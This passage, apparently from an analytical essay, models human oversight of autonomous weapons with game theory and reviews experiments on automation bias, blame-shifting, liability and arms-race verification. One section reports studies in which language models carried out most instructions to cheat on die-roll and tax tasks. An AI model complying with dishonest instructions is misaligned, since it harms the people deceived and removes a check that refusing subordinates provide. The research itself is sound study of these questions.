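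If the enemy can fool the drone, the drone's error rate becomes the enemy's strategic choice. Suppose the drone makes no mistakes of its own, but the enemy can plant decoys that lead it to propose strikes on civilians. Each decoy costs the enemy 6, and a wrong strike is worth 10 to it as propaganda. If the operator always checked, decoys would not be worth planting, and without decoys the operator would stop checking. In equilibrium the operator checks half the proposals and decoys cause 2.5% of them, so 1.5 wrong strikes per 100 proposals go ahead. If engineers improve the drone's recognition so that a convincing decoy costs 8, decoys still cause 2.5% of the proposals, but the operator checks only a quarter of them, and wrong strikes rise to 2 per 100. The decoys disappear only when they cost more than 10. If heavier punishment of the operator doubles *L*, the operator checks just as often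 as before, but the enemy plants half as many decoys.

### Measuring the operator's share

A commander could look for rubber-stamping in the records with the ResQu model of Douer and Meyer, in which the operator's share is *H*(*X*|*Y*)/*H*(*X*), with *X* the operator's action and *Y* the machine's label. Suppose the machine labels 50 of 100 objects as targets, and the operator attacks 45 of those and 5 of the other 50. The operator attacks half of all the objects, so without the labels the uncertainty about each attack is one bit, as with a fair coin. Given the label, the operator goes against it one time in ten, and the remaining uncertainty is

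−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The operator's share is therefore 47%. If the operator overrides only one label in 50, the share is 14%, and if the operator never overrides any, it is 0%.

A careful operator can have a share of 0, because following the machine every time may be the best policy. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) gives an example from an Israeli dairy. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the operator can either start the cleaning cycle, which flushes the tank, or walk over and look inside first. A needless inspection costs 750 shekels in delay, and flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040. But 99.975% of the alerts are correct. Even when the operator remembers filling the tank recently and suspects a false alert, the chance that it holds milk is only about 0.2%, so the expected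 loss from flushing is about 11 shekels. Inspecting would save money only if the chance of a false alert were above about 13%. The best operator therefore always follows the alert and has a share of 0. Yet four of the five employees the researchers asked put most of the responsibility for a ruined tank on the operator.

The share is also an average over many decisions, so it doesn't show who caused one particular wrong strike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) develops further measures for this, two of which apply to a single past event.

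In the laboratory, people often contribute more than the model predicts. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to play factory inspectors. On each trial a student saw a rectangle representing an item and judged from its length whether the item was intact or defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths of the two kinds overlapped, a lot for half the students and only a little for the other half. A red or green light showed the machine's classification. Every student did 100 trials with a machine that was right 69% of the time and 100 with one that was right 87% of the time, and gained or lost points for their answers. Afterwards they rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much they, rather than the machine, had contributed.

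| Student's own ability | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were fairly close except when students who were poor at the task worked with a good machine. Those students overrated their own judgement and did worse than if they had just followed the light. The students' sense of how much they contributed followed the same pattern as their measured shares. They rated another person's responsibility in the same situation about as high as their own.

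The students' opinion of the machine seems to have affected how responsible they felt more than their actual contribution did. This matters for the checking game if *L* includes guilt. Suppose an operator who admires the machine feels less guilty about its mistakes, and *L* falls from 100 to 60. Checking is then no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 4.2%, a much higher threshold than with the original loss.

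The experiment is weaker evidence of whether operators bother to check at all, because each rectangle stayed on the screen for up to 30 seconds and looking at it took almost no effort. Douer and Meyer were mainly testing how people combine advice with what they have already seen.

### Automation bias among civilians and cadets

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn studied it in a military task with 9,000 adults from nine countries, including China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape and practised five times with feedback. They then identified partly obscured aircraft in ten rounds, with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After a participant's first answer, a supposed team member usually suggested an identification, and the participant could switch. Horowitz and Kahn randomly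 varied whether this adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been through "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Their willingness to follow the algorithm depended on their knowledge of AI and experience using it. The estimated probability of switching was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for people with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know.

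However, switching is not always a mistake. About half the advice was right by design, and participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing. Someone with that record had good reason to defer to an algorithm that had supposedly passed extensive tests. The curve is therefore a better measure of willingness to defer than of bias.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. For only the rounds in which the algorithm was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians, after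 adjusting for practice scores, background in AI and other differences.

Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject correct advice. They cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane. The researchers found algorithm aversion in 44% of trials for cadets and 45% for civilians, but those figures are probably too high. The number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figures seem to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch.

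Cadets paid more attention than civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it had passed extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, while civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases. The checking game predicts this adjustment, since operators have more reason to defer when they believe the error rate is lower. But the advice was equally unreliable under both descriptions, and responding to test results makes operators safer only if those results hold in the field.

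Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets differed from them in many ways besides training. Everyone also had to answer before seeing the advice. The task therefore tested whether people abandon a judgement they have already made, but a tired operator may never make one.

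A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, fits the checking game better. It found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues see automation bias mainly as a problem of human factors and training. If the checking game is right, some of that bias is a sensible response to a machine that is rarely wrong, and teaching operators the machine's true error rate could lead them to check less. Training would still help operators who overestimate the machine or don't know how to check it.

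### Changing the operator's incentives

The effect of a remedy depends on which part of *ecL* > *k* it changes. If a machine has an error rate of 1%, a check saves the operator 0.8 but *k* is 2, so the operator doesn't check and one wrong strike per 100 proposals goes ahead. The estimates below come from the checking game, not from trials with weapon operators.

The most direct remedy is to make checking easier. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely. For this operator, a better screen would have to reduce the effort of checking from 2 to below 0.8.

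Commanders could also mix false targets into the real proposals and penalise operators who approve them. If 6% of the proposals are false targets and the penalty for approving one is 50, a check reduces the operator's expected penalty by 0.8 × 0.06 × 50 = 2.4 from false targets alone. That is more than the effort of 2, so the operator checks however rarely the machine errs, and wrong strikes fall from 1 to 0.2 per 100 real proposals. The commander also learns how many false targets each operator catches, which makes attention partly observable. But the false targets have to resemble the machine's real mistakes, or operators will learn to spot only the false ones. The software must also reliably cancel any strike on a false target that an operator approves. If the machine's error rate falls below 0.25%, the false targets make operators carry out checks that are no longer worth the effort.

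A limit on the share of proposals an operator may approve works less well. Suppose the limit is 95 of every 100. An inattentive operator can refuse five at random, which stops almost no wrong strikes and loses about five good ones. A careful operator still has to refuse about four good strikes to meet the quota. A limit on approvals per hour makes more sense because, like the five-second minimum that ARI proposes, it gives the operator time to check. If unhurried checking takes an effort of only 0.5, the operator will check the 1% machine. The commander loses any targets that escape during the delay.

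Random audits can penalise operators for failing to check or for approving wrongly. If an auditor reviews 5% of approvals and imposes a penalty of 30 whenever the operator did not check, checking avoids a further expected penalty of 1.5 and becomes worthwhile. But the auditor sees only traces of a check, such as whether the operator opened the image and for how long, and a bored operator can leave those traces without thinking about the target. Auditors could instead penalise only wrong approvals, but these are so rare that the penalty would have to exceed 3,000, thirty times the operator's original loss, to have the same effect. False targets avoid this problem because the commander knows the right answer for each one.

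Requiring a second operator's approval can let more wrong strikes through, because each operator may rely on the other. If a machine has an error rate of 4% and a check misses a fifth of mistakes, one operator working alone checks everything, and 0.8 wrong strikes per 100 proposals go ahead. Suppose instead that two operators must approve each strike, and each loses 100 if a wrong one goes ahead. When one checks everything, a second check reduces the other's expected loss by only 0.64, while the effort of checking is equivalent to a loss of 2. In one equilibrium, therefore, one operator does all the checking, and as many wrong strikes go ahead as before. If neither knows who is supposed to check, there is another equilibrium in which each checks about 47% of proposals at random. About 1.6 wrong strikes per 100 then go ahead, nearly twice as many as with one operator. If the two share the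 loss, so that each loses only 50, neither checks and all 4 wrong strikes per 100 go ahead.

A second operator helps more when the machine makes more errors. At an error rate of 10%, two operators who decide independently whether to check each check about 94% of proposals, and wrong strikes fall from 2 per 100 with one operator to about 0.6 with two. For machines with error rates between 2.5% and about 5.6%, two independent operators do worse than one.

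False targets can restore the benefit if the commander scores each operator separately. With the 4% machine, both operators then check everything, and wrong strikes fall to 0.16 per 100 if their mistakes are independent. If they watch the same blurred video, they may miss the same civilians, and the figure could be as high as 0.8, the same as with one attentive operator.

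## How blame affects the choice to delegate

Commanders, like operators, need a reason to take care. The strike example assumed one by having the commander count the full harm of each civilian strike, −60. A commander who expects an inquiry to put half the blame on the software might count only −30. Changing this invented number is enough to reverse the decision about human approval.

For this commander, the drone alone yields 9 − 3 = 6 per object, and the drone with the fallible operator yields 8.1 − 1.5 = 6.6. The operator's approval now adds only 0.6 instead of 2.1, so the commander removes the operator if waiting lowers the payoff by 1. This is a mistake when all the harm is counted, because the payoff falls from 4.1 to 3 and civilian strikes double. The earlier threshold of −38 implies that the commander accepts the delay only when bearing more than about 63% of the harm.

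This calculation gives the commander the same share of the blame whether or not an operator approved the strike. In practice the share probably depends on who made the last decision, and economists have measured this effect when the stakes are small sums of money.

### Experiments on shifting blame

Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether doing so deflects blame. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. In each group, an allocator could split 20 points equally, so that everyone got 5, or unequally, so that the allocator and a second player got 9 each and two receivers got 1 each. The allocator could also pass the choice to the second player, who then had to choose. Afterwards one receiver, picked at random, could give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others. Each point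 was worth 3 Swiss francs. The table gives the average number of points that receivers took when the split was unequal.

| How the unequal split came about | Taken from the allocator | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The allocator chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The allocator delegated and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The same, but the allocator had no power to choose it directly | 1.53 | 2.85 |
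| The allocator delegated to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Passing the choice to another person reduced the allocator's punishment by more than two-thirds, even though the allocator could have guaranteed an equal split. When receivers could punish, 56% of allocators delegated, compared with 17% when they could not. Allocators who delegated could expect 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the equal split and 4.73 for choosing the unequal one, because 40% of the delegates chose the unequal split and took most of the punishment for it. In a version with ten rounds, receivers did not learn to punish allocators more for delegating. Allocators delegated more as they gained experience, in 53% of the first five rounds and 66% of the last five.

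The die was a computer program that chose the unequal split with probability 0.4, the same rate as the human delegates. Allocators who used it were punished less than those who chose the unequal split themselves, but more than those who delegated to a person. They lost 64% as many points as allocators in the same version who chose the unequal split themselves, while the figure for delegating to a person was 31%. Bartling and Fischbacher propose to measure a player's responsibility by how much that player's action raised the probability of the bad outcome, with no responsibility assigned to chance. This measure predicted punishment better than theories based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions. But under it, an allocator whose die comes up unfair is fully responsible, and the receivers punished such allocators less than full responsibility would imply.

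An autonomous weapon could resemble either the die or the second player, depending on whether the people who assign blame regard it as a tool or as a decision-maker. Suppose, for illustration, that blame for a strike divides as it did in Zurich. If people regard the drone as a die, the commander bears 64% of the harm when the drone attacks alone and 31% when an operator approved the attack. After the loss from delay, the commander gets about 5.15 with the drone alone, 6.18 with the fallible operator and 6.16 with the rubber-stamping one. This commander keeps a human in the loop mainly to share the blame, and has almost no reason to prefer the fallible operator to the rubber-stamping one, even though the fallible operator is worth 1.68 more per object when all the harm counts. If people regard the drone as a second decision-maker, the commander bears 31% either way. The drone alone then yields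 7.16, so the commander removes the operator.

The percentages are a weak guide to war because the receivers knew exactly who had chosen what and could punish them at once. People who lose relatives in a strike can rarely find out who made the decision or punish them quickly, so a commander worries more about superiors, courts and voters.

### Machines as delegates

Delegation can change behaviour even when nobody has the power to punish. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid Americans recruited online one cent for each point they reported over ten die rolls, so participants could earn more by lying. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had a simple program report for them. About 75% of participants were honest when they had to state what the program should report for each possible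 roll, about 50% when they chose a set of example reports for it to learn from, and about 15% when they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to self-image, since a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without spelling it out. The figure for the dial may exaggerate the effect, because anyone who moved it even one notch away from accuracy counted as dishonest. However, the main results also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls. In a second study, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did so whichever method they had, so there was no sign that being able to give vague instructions made people more likely to delegate.

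The commander of the armed drone in the first section has a similar choice of methods. Typing in a threshold of 0.5 requires the commander to state how much risk to civilians is acceptable, while moving a slider towards "mission success" lets the commander accept a risk without putting a number on it.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. They asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked people to in the die task, and only slightly more often in a task about declaring income for tax. Obedience differed more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money, while the four language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. Adding an explicit ban to the end of each instruction reduced the models' compliance the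 most. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently. Even so, a human subordinate can check a commander by refusing a bad order, and replacing that person with a drone that only applies its settings removes this check.

Other experiments suggest that people behave more fairly when they act through a machine. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, had 197 people offer a partner a share of 20 lottery tickets. Those who programmed an agent to make the offer offered 7.22 tickets on average, and those who made it directly offered 6.39. In a second experiment, the partner offered only two or three tickets. People accepted 62% of these offers when they answered directly and 39% when they had programmed an agent's answers in advance. The researchers suggest that planning for every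 possible offer makes people rely more on fairness norms.

Their agents had almost no autonomy, since each one made exactly the offer or reply that its owner had entered. This set-up most resembles the condition in which Köbis and colleagues required a rule for every roll, which was the delegation condition with the most honest reporting. How explicit the instructions are may explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it, because even people who wrote explicit rules were less honest than people who reported for themselves. The difference in offers was also small and only just statistically significant. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* also reports a benefit from delegation, in a game in which a group shares a risk. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) review research on people and AI systems in *Social physics in the age of artificial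 intelligence*, and still list whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest as an open question.

### Judgments about lethal strikes

None of these tasks involved killing. Participants played for cents, francs and lottery tickets, and could at worst leave someone with less money. People who let a program misreport a die roll may take more care over a missile strike. But a civilian death also brings far more blame, so a commander has a stronger reason to shift it.

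Research on lethal force mostly asks members of the public to judge someone else's decision. In the three surveys of *AI in the Sky* (2019), an AI system, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot had to either launch a missile strike on a terrorist compound, which would endanger a child, or cancel it. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reviews research on life-and-death decisions and concludes that many people are inclined to judge a machine's decision morally, and that people apply the same norms to machines and humans when asked what each should do. This makes it more plausible that the public would treat a drone as the receivers treated the second player than as they treated the die. But applying the same norms to drones and humans doesn't determine how people would divide the blame between a drone and the commander who sent it.

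Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) study blame more directly in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*. In three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans, they varied how autonomous a military system was and measured, among other outcomes, how much people blamed the drone's operator when a mistake killed civilians. A commander deciding whether to keep the operator would also need to know how much blame would fall on the commander. That decision depends on how much blame the commander expects, even if the expectation is wrong, and surveys of the public cannot show what commanders expect.

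### The responsibility gap

Blame that moves from a commander to a drone may end up with nobody, since no court can punish a drone. The philosopher Robert Sparrow based a 2007 argument against autonomous weapons on this problem. Simpson and Müller (2016) set out his argument and reject it in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. Sparrow imagines a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. He argues that the designers are not responsible, because they built the weapon to learn and to act in ways they could not predict. The commander is not responsible, because commanders answer for their orders and not for a subordinate's departures from them. In his view, the machine is not responsible because it cannot suffer punishment. If it could, its own life would matter morally, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would only risk one such life instead of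 another. Sparrow holds that somebody must be responsible for every killing in war, so he concludes that it is wrong for armies to use weapons that are likely to kill without anyone being responsible.

Simpson and Müller reject the claim that a commander cannot fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does. They compare the weapon to a child soldier, who also acts with some independence but is not fully responsible. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Arming someone who lacks the competence to use a weapon is negligent, like letting a learner drive alone. On this view, a weapon's unpredictability does not excuse the commander, because it was a reason not to launch the weapon.

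Simpson and Müller accept a narrower responsibility gap, which they explain using the example of a bridge. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather. If it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. For an autonomous weapon, it would include how often the weapon may attack non-combatants. If the limit were one non-combatant for every 100 combatants attacked, nobody would be to blame for that one death, as long as everyone involved had done their part. Regulators would be to blame if they had set no standard, engineers if they had failed to meet it, and soldiers if they had used the weapon outside its permitted conditions.

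A risk limit above zero needs a justification that the people at risk could accept. Simpson and Müller require that the weapon put the enemy's non-combatants at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the remaining risk be as low as technology allows. If the weapon meets both requirements, non-combatants are safer, though the army that deploys it gains more because its soldiers leave the battlefield. Similarly, a dam creates a new danger for the villagers below it, but they should still welcome it if it prevents more drownings than it might cause.

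It is hard to tell whether a weapon stays within its limit. Simpson and Müller point out that one patient's hallucinations cannot show whether a malaria drug causes them in more than a permitted 1 in 1,000 cases. Likewise, if the limit for a drone is one wrong strike per 100, a drone that errs twice as often still has about a 40% chance of making no more than one wrong strike in its first 100. Until somebody has counted many strikes, a commander can describe almost any civilian death as the one the limit allows. Overton complains that the British ministry fails to record civilian harm, and without such records nobody can enforce a tolerance level.

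Under the doctrine of command responsibility in international criminal law, commanders are liable for crimes they did not order if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing them and failed to prevent or punish them. There is a good case for treating autonomous weapons in a similar way, because the commander chooses the area, the time and the settings, can decline to launch, and can ground the other drones after the first wrong strike. Without the words "should have known", a commander who did not read the weapon's trial results would be less likely to be held liable, and so would have an incentive not to read them.

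The doctrine of command responsibility presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, but a drone has no criminal intent. Prosecutors would need either a change in the law or a charge based on the commander's own decision to launch. A commander can also know only what others have disclosed. If the trials understated the drone's error rate, the person who should have known may be the official who approved the trials. Simpson and Müller likewise expect the blame for unjust killings by autonomous weapons to fall mostly on senior officers and politicians.

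### Who takes care under each liability rule

A law can make somebody pay for harm without blaming them for it. Under strict liability, the liable party pays for every accident, however careful it was, while under a fault rule it pays only if it took too little care. The choice of rule affects who has a reason to prevent wrong strikes.

This example extends the earlier strike example with the fallible operator and a delay that lowers the payoff by 1. The maker can now add an abort function that turns the drone away from a fifth of the civilian vehicles it is about to hit, at a cost of 0.4 per object. The liable party pays 60 for each civilian strike, and nobody else bears any of the harm. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are illustrative.

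| Who is liable | Operator kept | Abort function fitted | Payoff with all harm counted | Civilian strikes per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | No | 3 | 10 |
| The commander, if at fault | Yes | No | 4.1 | 5 |
| The state, strictly | Yes | Yes | 4.3 | 4 |
| The maker, strictly | No | Yes | 3.8 | 8 |

Under the fault rule, removing the operator counts as carelessness. The commander gets 7.1 by keeping the operator and 3 by removing them, so the operator stays. The maker owes nothing and leaves out the abort function. This outcome requires the court to tell a careful operator from a careless one, which is no easier for it than for the commander. If any human approval clears the commander of fault, the commander's best choice is an operator who rubber-stamps strikes. That operator vetoes fewer good strikes, so the commander gets 7.82. With all the harm counted, the payoff is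 2.42, which is worse than with no liability.

A fault rule can also fail to prevent attacks that nobody should make, however carefully. If only 75% of the objects are military, attacking them with the fallible operator produces a net loss of 1.75 per object once all the harm is counted. But a commander who kept the operator has met the standard of care, so he or she is not liable and still gains 5.75. To prevent these attacks, the court would have to treat the decision to attack as careless in itself.

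Strict liability gives the state a reason to hold fire in that case. It also does best in the table, because the state buys the drones and writes the orders, and so controls both precautions. Victims would not need to prove what went wrong inside the software. But the state still has to make commanders, who pay nothing themselves, keep the operator, and the payment has to match the harm. If the state paid only 15 for each civilian strike, its best choice would be to use neither the operator nor the abort function, as if nobody were liable. A government at war might also refuse to pay the enemy's civilians. Simpson and Müller suggest in a footnote that even if morality tolerates some failures, a law that tolerates none could prevent many unjust deaths through the incentives it creates.

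If the maker is liable, it fits the abort function, which costs it 0.4 and saves it 1.2 per object. The commander, who no longer pays for mistakes, removes the operator. The maker may also make the drone too cautious. The right threshold for attacking is still about 86% when all the harm is counted, but a maker that gains only 1 from each hit and pays 60 for each mistake would set it at 98%. The drone would then spare many real tanks, and commanders would try to bypass the setting. The maker could instead charge more for drones that attack without an operator's approval. This would give the army a reason to keep the operator, but only if the maker can find out how the army uses the drones.

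Blame can also keep a safer weapon out of use. Suppose human crews hit civilians in 5 of every 100 strikes and an autonomous weapon does so in 3, with the same military results. If a state loses 60 each time a strike hits civilians, its average loss per strike is 3 with the crews and 1.8 with the weapon, so it chooses the weapon. A commander under a fault rule may still choose the crew. Using a crew is accepted practice, so the commander is not penalized for its mistakes, but a court may see any mistake by the new weapon as the result of a reckless decision to deploy it. If the commander keeps the crew, two more strikes in every 100 hit civilians. Fear of public blame has a similar effect if people divide blame as the Zurich students did and regard the weapon as a die. The commander would then prefer the weapon only if it erred less than about half as often as the crew.

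A law could protect commanders who use a weapon only within limits that regulators have tested, which is close to what Simpson and Müller propose. The limits would also have to include rules on when a strike needs an operator's approval. Otherwise the law would also protect a commander who removed an operator who should have been kept.

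## Whether rival states can hold back from autonomy

A law that requires one army to keep human operators does not bind the opposing army. Al Carns, then the British armed forces minister, used this point to argue for taking the human out of the process when necessary. The strength of this argument depends on how much a state gains by delegating while its rival holds back, and on how bad the result is when both delegate.

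### Three games between two states

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to restrain or to delegate. A state that restrains requires an operator's approval for every attack, and a state that delegates lets its weapons choose their targets. Neither knows the other's decision when it makes its own. Each gets 3 if both restrain, and a state that restrains while its rival delegates gets 0. Like the earlier numbers, these payoffs are illustrative, not estimates. The chance of war is also fixed in this example, although weapons that spare a state's own soldiers may make war easier to start. The payoffs for delegating while the rival restrains and for both delegating determine which game the states are in.

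| Game | Payoff from delegating alone | Payoff if both delegate | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 1 | Both delegate |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 1 | Both restrain, or both delegate |
| Chicken | 4 | −1 | One delegates and the other restrains |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state does better by delegating, whether or not its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival delegates. Both therefore delegate and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Promises don't help, because even a state that fully trusted its rival would gain by delegating. Restraint requires either a penalty of more than 1 for delegating or repeated play, in which the rival can retaliate in later rounds.

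The Stag Hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Here a state that delegates alone gets only 2, perhaps because allies would object, so it prefers restraint if it is sure its rival will also hold back. If it expects the rival to hold back with probability *q*, restraint yields 3*q* and delegation yields 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* is above one half. Visits, shared test results or a joint declaration could be enough to give states the reassurance they need.

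In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. When two states play it over autonomous weapons, each loses 1 if both delegate, perhaps because their weapons might start fighting by accident. A state that is sure its rival will delegate does best to hold back and get 0. But if it is sure its rival will hold back, it delegates and gets 4, so reassurance makes restraint less likely. Both will hold back only if each believes the other would answer delegation with delegation. That threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would lower the rival's own payoff from 0 to −1, which is one reason a state might want to make retaliation automatic.

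Carns's argument holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, where a state does best to delegate if its rival does, but not in Chicken.

### How long cheating can stay hidden

Rival states usually face the same choice year after year, and this can make restraint possible even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let *d* be the weight that a state puts on the next period compared with the present one. It is lower if the leaders are impatient or expect the rivalry to end soon. Suppose both states restrain until one finds the other delegating, and then both delegate for good. If cheating takes *k* periods to detect, the cheat gets 4 in each of those periods and 1 in every later one. A payoff of 1 in every period for ever is worth 1/(1 − *d*) today, so restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and cheating is worth

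[4(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *d*ᵏ]/(1 − *d*).

Restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3*d*ᵏ, which simplifies to

*d*ᵏ ≥ 1/3.

At *d* = 0.9, restraint can survive a delay of ten periods (0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35) but not eleven (about 0.31). At *d* = 0.8 it can survive only four, and at *d* = 0.5 only one. If the payoff from delegating alone were 6 instead of 4, the limit at *d* = 0.9 would fall from ten periods to four. If instead the payoff from mutual delegation were 0 rather than 1, the limit would rise to thirteen, because a state that cheated would have more to lose.

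Meeting this condition makes restraint possible but not certain, since both states delegating from the start is still an equilibrium. Each state can either honour the agreement until it catches the rival cheating or delegate at once. This choice is now a Stag Hunt, and how much trust a state needs depends on how long detection takes. At *d* = 0.9, if cheating is detected after one period, honouring the agreement is the better choice as long as the rival is more than 6% likely to do the same. This threshold rises to 35% with a delay of five periods and 93% with ten. Slow detection can therefore prevent an agreement even when the delay is well below the ten-period limit.

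### Checking software

A ban on removing human approval is hard to verify. Wilmes (2023), in *Modelling a Race for Autonomy*, points out that inspectors cannot count autonomy the way they count nuclear weapons. States are unlikely to share their software or their plans for using it, and armies can adapt civilian robots that have more autonomy than a treaty would allow in a weapon.

A weapon's hardware sometimes shows whether a person could have approved its target after launch. The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no control antennas, so nobody could have done so by radio. But the presence of an antenna is weak evidence that a drone needs approval to strike, because that requirement may be only a software setting. A state could show inspectors a drone that requires human approval and load software that removes the requirement the next day.

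Ukraine's autonomous attacks of 2024 became public about two years later, which gives a rough idea of how long such a change can stay hidden. If a period is a year and *d* is 0.9, that delay is well within the limit. But Ukrainians disclosed these attacks themselves, and a state breaking a treaty would try to hide its own for longer.

Inspectors can also accuse an honest state. Suppose the agreement collapses for good with probability *p* in each period when one state cheats, and with probability *f* in each period when both comply. The average value per period is then 1 + 2(1 − *d*)/(1 − *d* + *df*) for restraint and 1 + 3(1 − *d*)/(1 − *d* + *dp*) for cheating, so restraint holds when

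*p* ≥ (1 − *d*)/(2*d*) + 1.5*f*.

At *d* = 0.9 and with no false alarms, a detection rate of about 6% per period is enough. Exposure then takes 18 periods on average, but the chance of much earlier exposure deters cheating. If false alarms end the agreement in 5% of periods, the required rate is 13%. If inspectors cannot tell compliant software from the forbidden kind, *p* equals *f* and the condition can never hold. Inspecting more often would only produce more false alarms.

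The repeated game also assumes that cheating brings a small gain in every period. A state might instead comply for years and change the setting on the first day of a war. Its rival would find out quickly, but punishment would then matter only if the rivalry continued after the war. Even if detection takes one period, restraint requires a *d* of at least 1/3, and a state that expects the war to settle everything may put less weight on the future than that.

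### A simulated race for autonomy

In the same work, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research institute TNO, Wilmes simulates thirty years of rivalry between two fictional nations. Nation A is a rich leading power, while Nation B is poorer but has a faster-growing economy. Each nation estimates how many autonomous systems the other has, decides how far ahead it wants to be and orders more if it falls short. Better weapons, more personnel and larger conventional forces on the other side increase the number it wants. The model also tracks the quality of the weapons and the money and people they need. Research, procurement and recruitment take time, so each nation reacts late.

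Wilmes models human control as the number of operators each system needs. She sets this number higher for A because she assumes A has stricter ethical standards.

| Assumption | Nation A | Nation B |
|---|---|---|
| Operators per autonomous system | 0.5 to 10 | 0.01 to 2 |
| Cost per person | $50,000 to $250,000 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| Autonomous systems at the start | 1,000 to 5,000 | 100 to 1,500 |
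| GDP at the start | $2 trillion to $20 trillion | $0.8 trillion to $2 trillion |
| GDP growth per year | 1% to 7% | 5% to 10% |

Wilmes ran the model 5,000 times with values drawn from these and other ranges. She counted a run as an arms race if either nation's military spending, as a share of GDP, rose by more than half within five years. About 40% of runs met this test. Races were more common when both nations reacted quickly to each other, when B started with few weapons and when B's AI developed fast. A nation won a run if its stock of autonomous systems, multiplied by their effectiveness, was larger than its rival's after thirty years. A won 24% of the races and half of the other runs. In the races that B won, A tended to need even more operators per system than usual.

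She then limited autonomy to level 5 on a ten-level scale, at which a system carries out its own suggestion only after a human approves it.

| When the limit applies | Runs with an arms race | Share of races won by A | Share of other runs won by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 24% | 50% |
| From the start | 24% | 10% | 50% |
| From year 15 | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Once either nation passes level 5 | 32% | 10% | 48% |

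The limits reduced the number of races, most of all when they applied from the start. In one passage of the thesis, Wilmes describes slightly more races with a limit from the start than with none, but her overall figures show 40% fewer. The limits also changed how nations competed in the remaining races. Without a limit, a nation with better weapons can feel secure with fewer of them. Once both nations have reached level 5, neither can gain an advantage by adding autonomy, so they compete mainly in numbers. Less autonomous weapons also need more operators, and because each nation treats the other's personnel as a threat, they start to compete in recruitment too.

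This is a system dynamics model, which follows stocks, flows and delays over time, not an equilibrium model. The two nations react by fixed rules, without considering what their rival will do next or whether they would gain by breaking the limit. The limit always holds because Wilmes imposes it. The simulation can therefore suggest what would happen if states kept an agreement, but not whether they would keep it.

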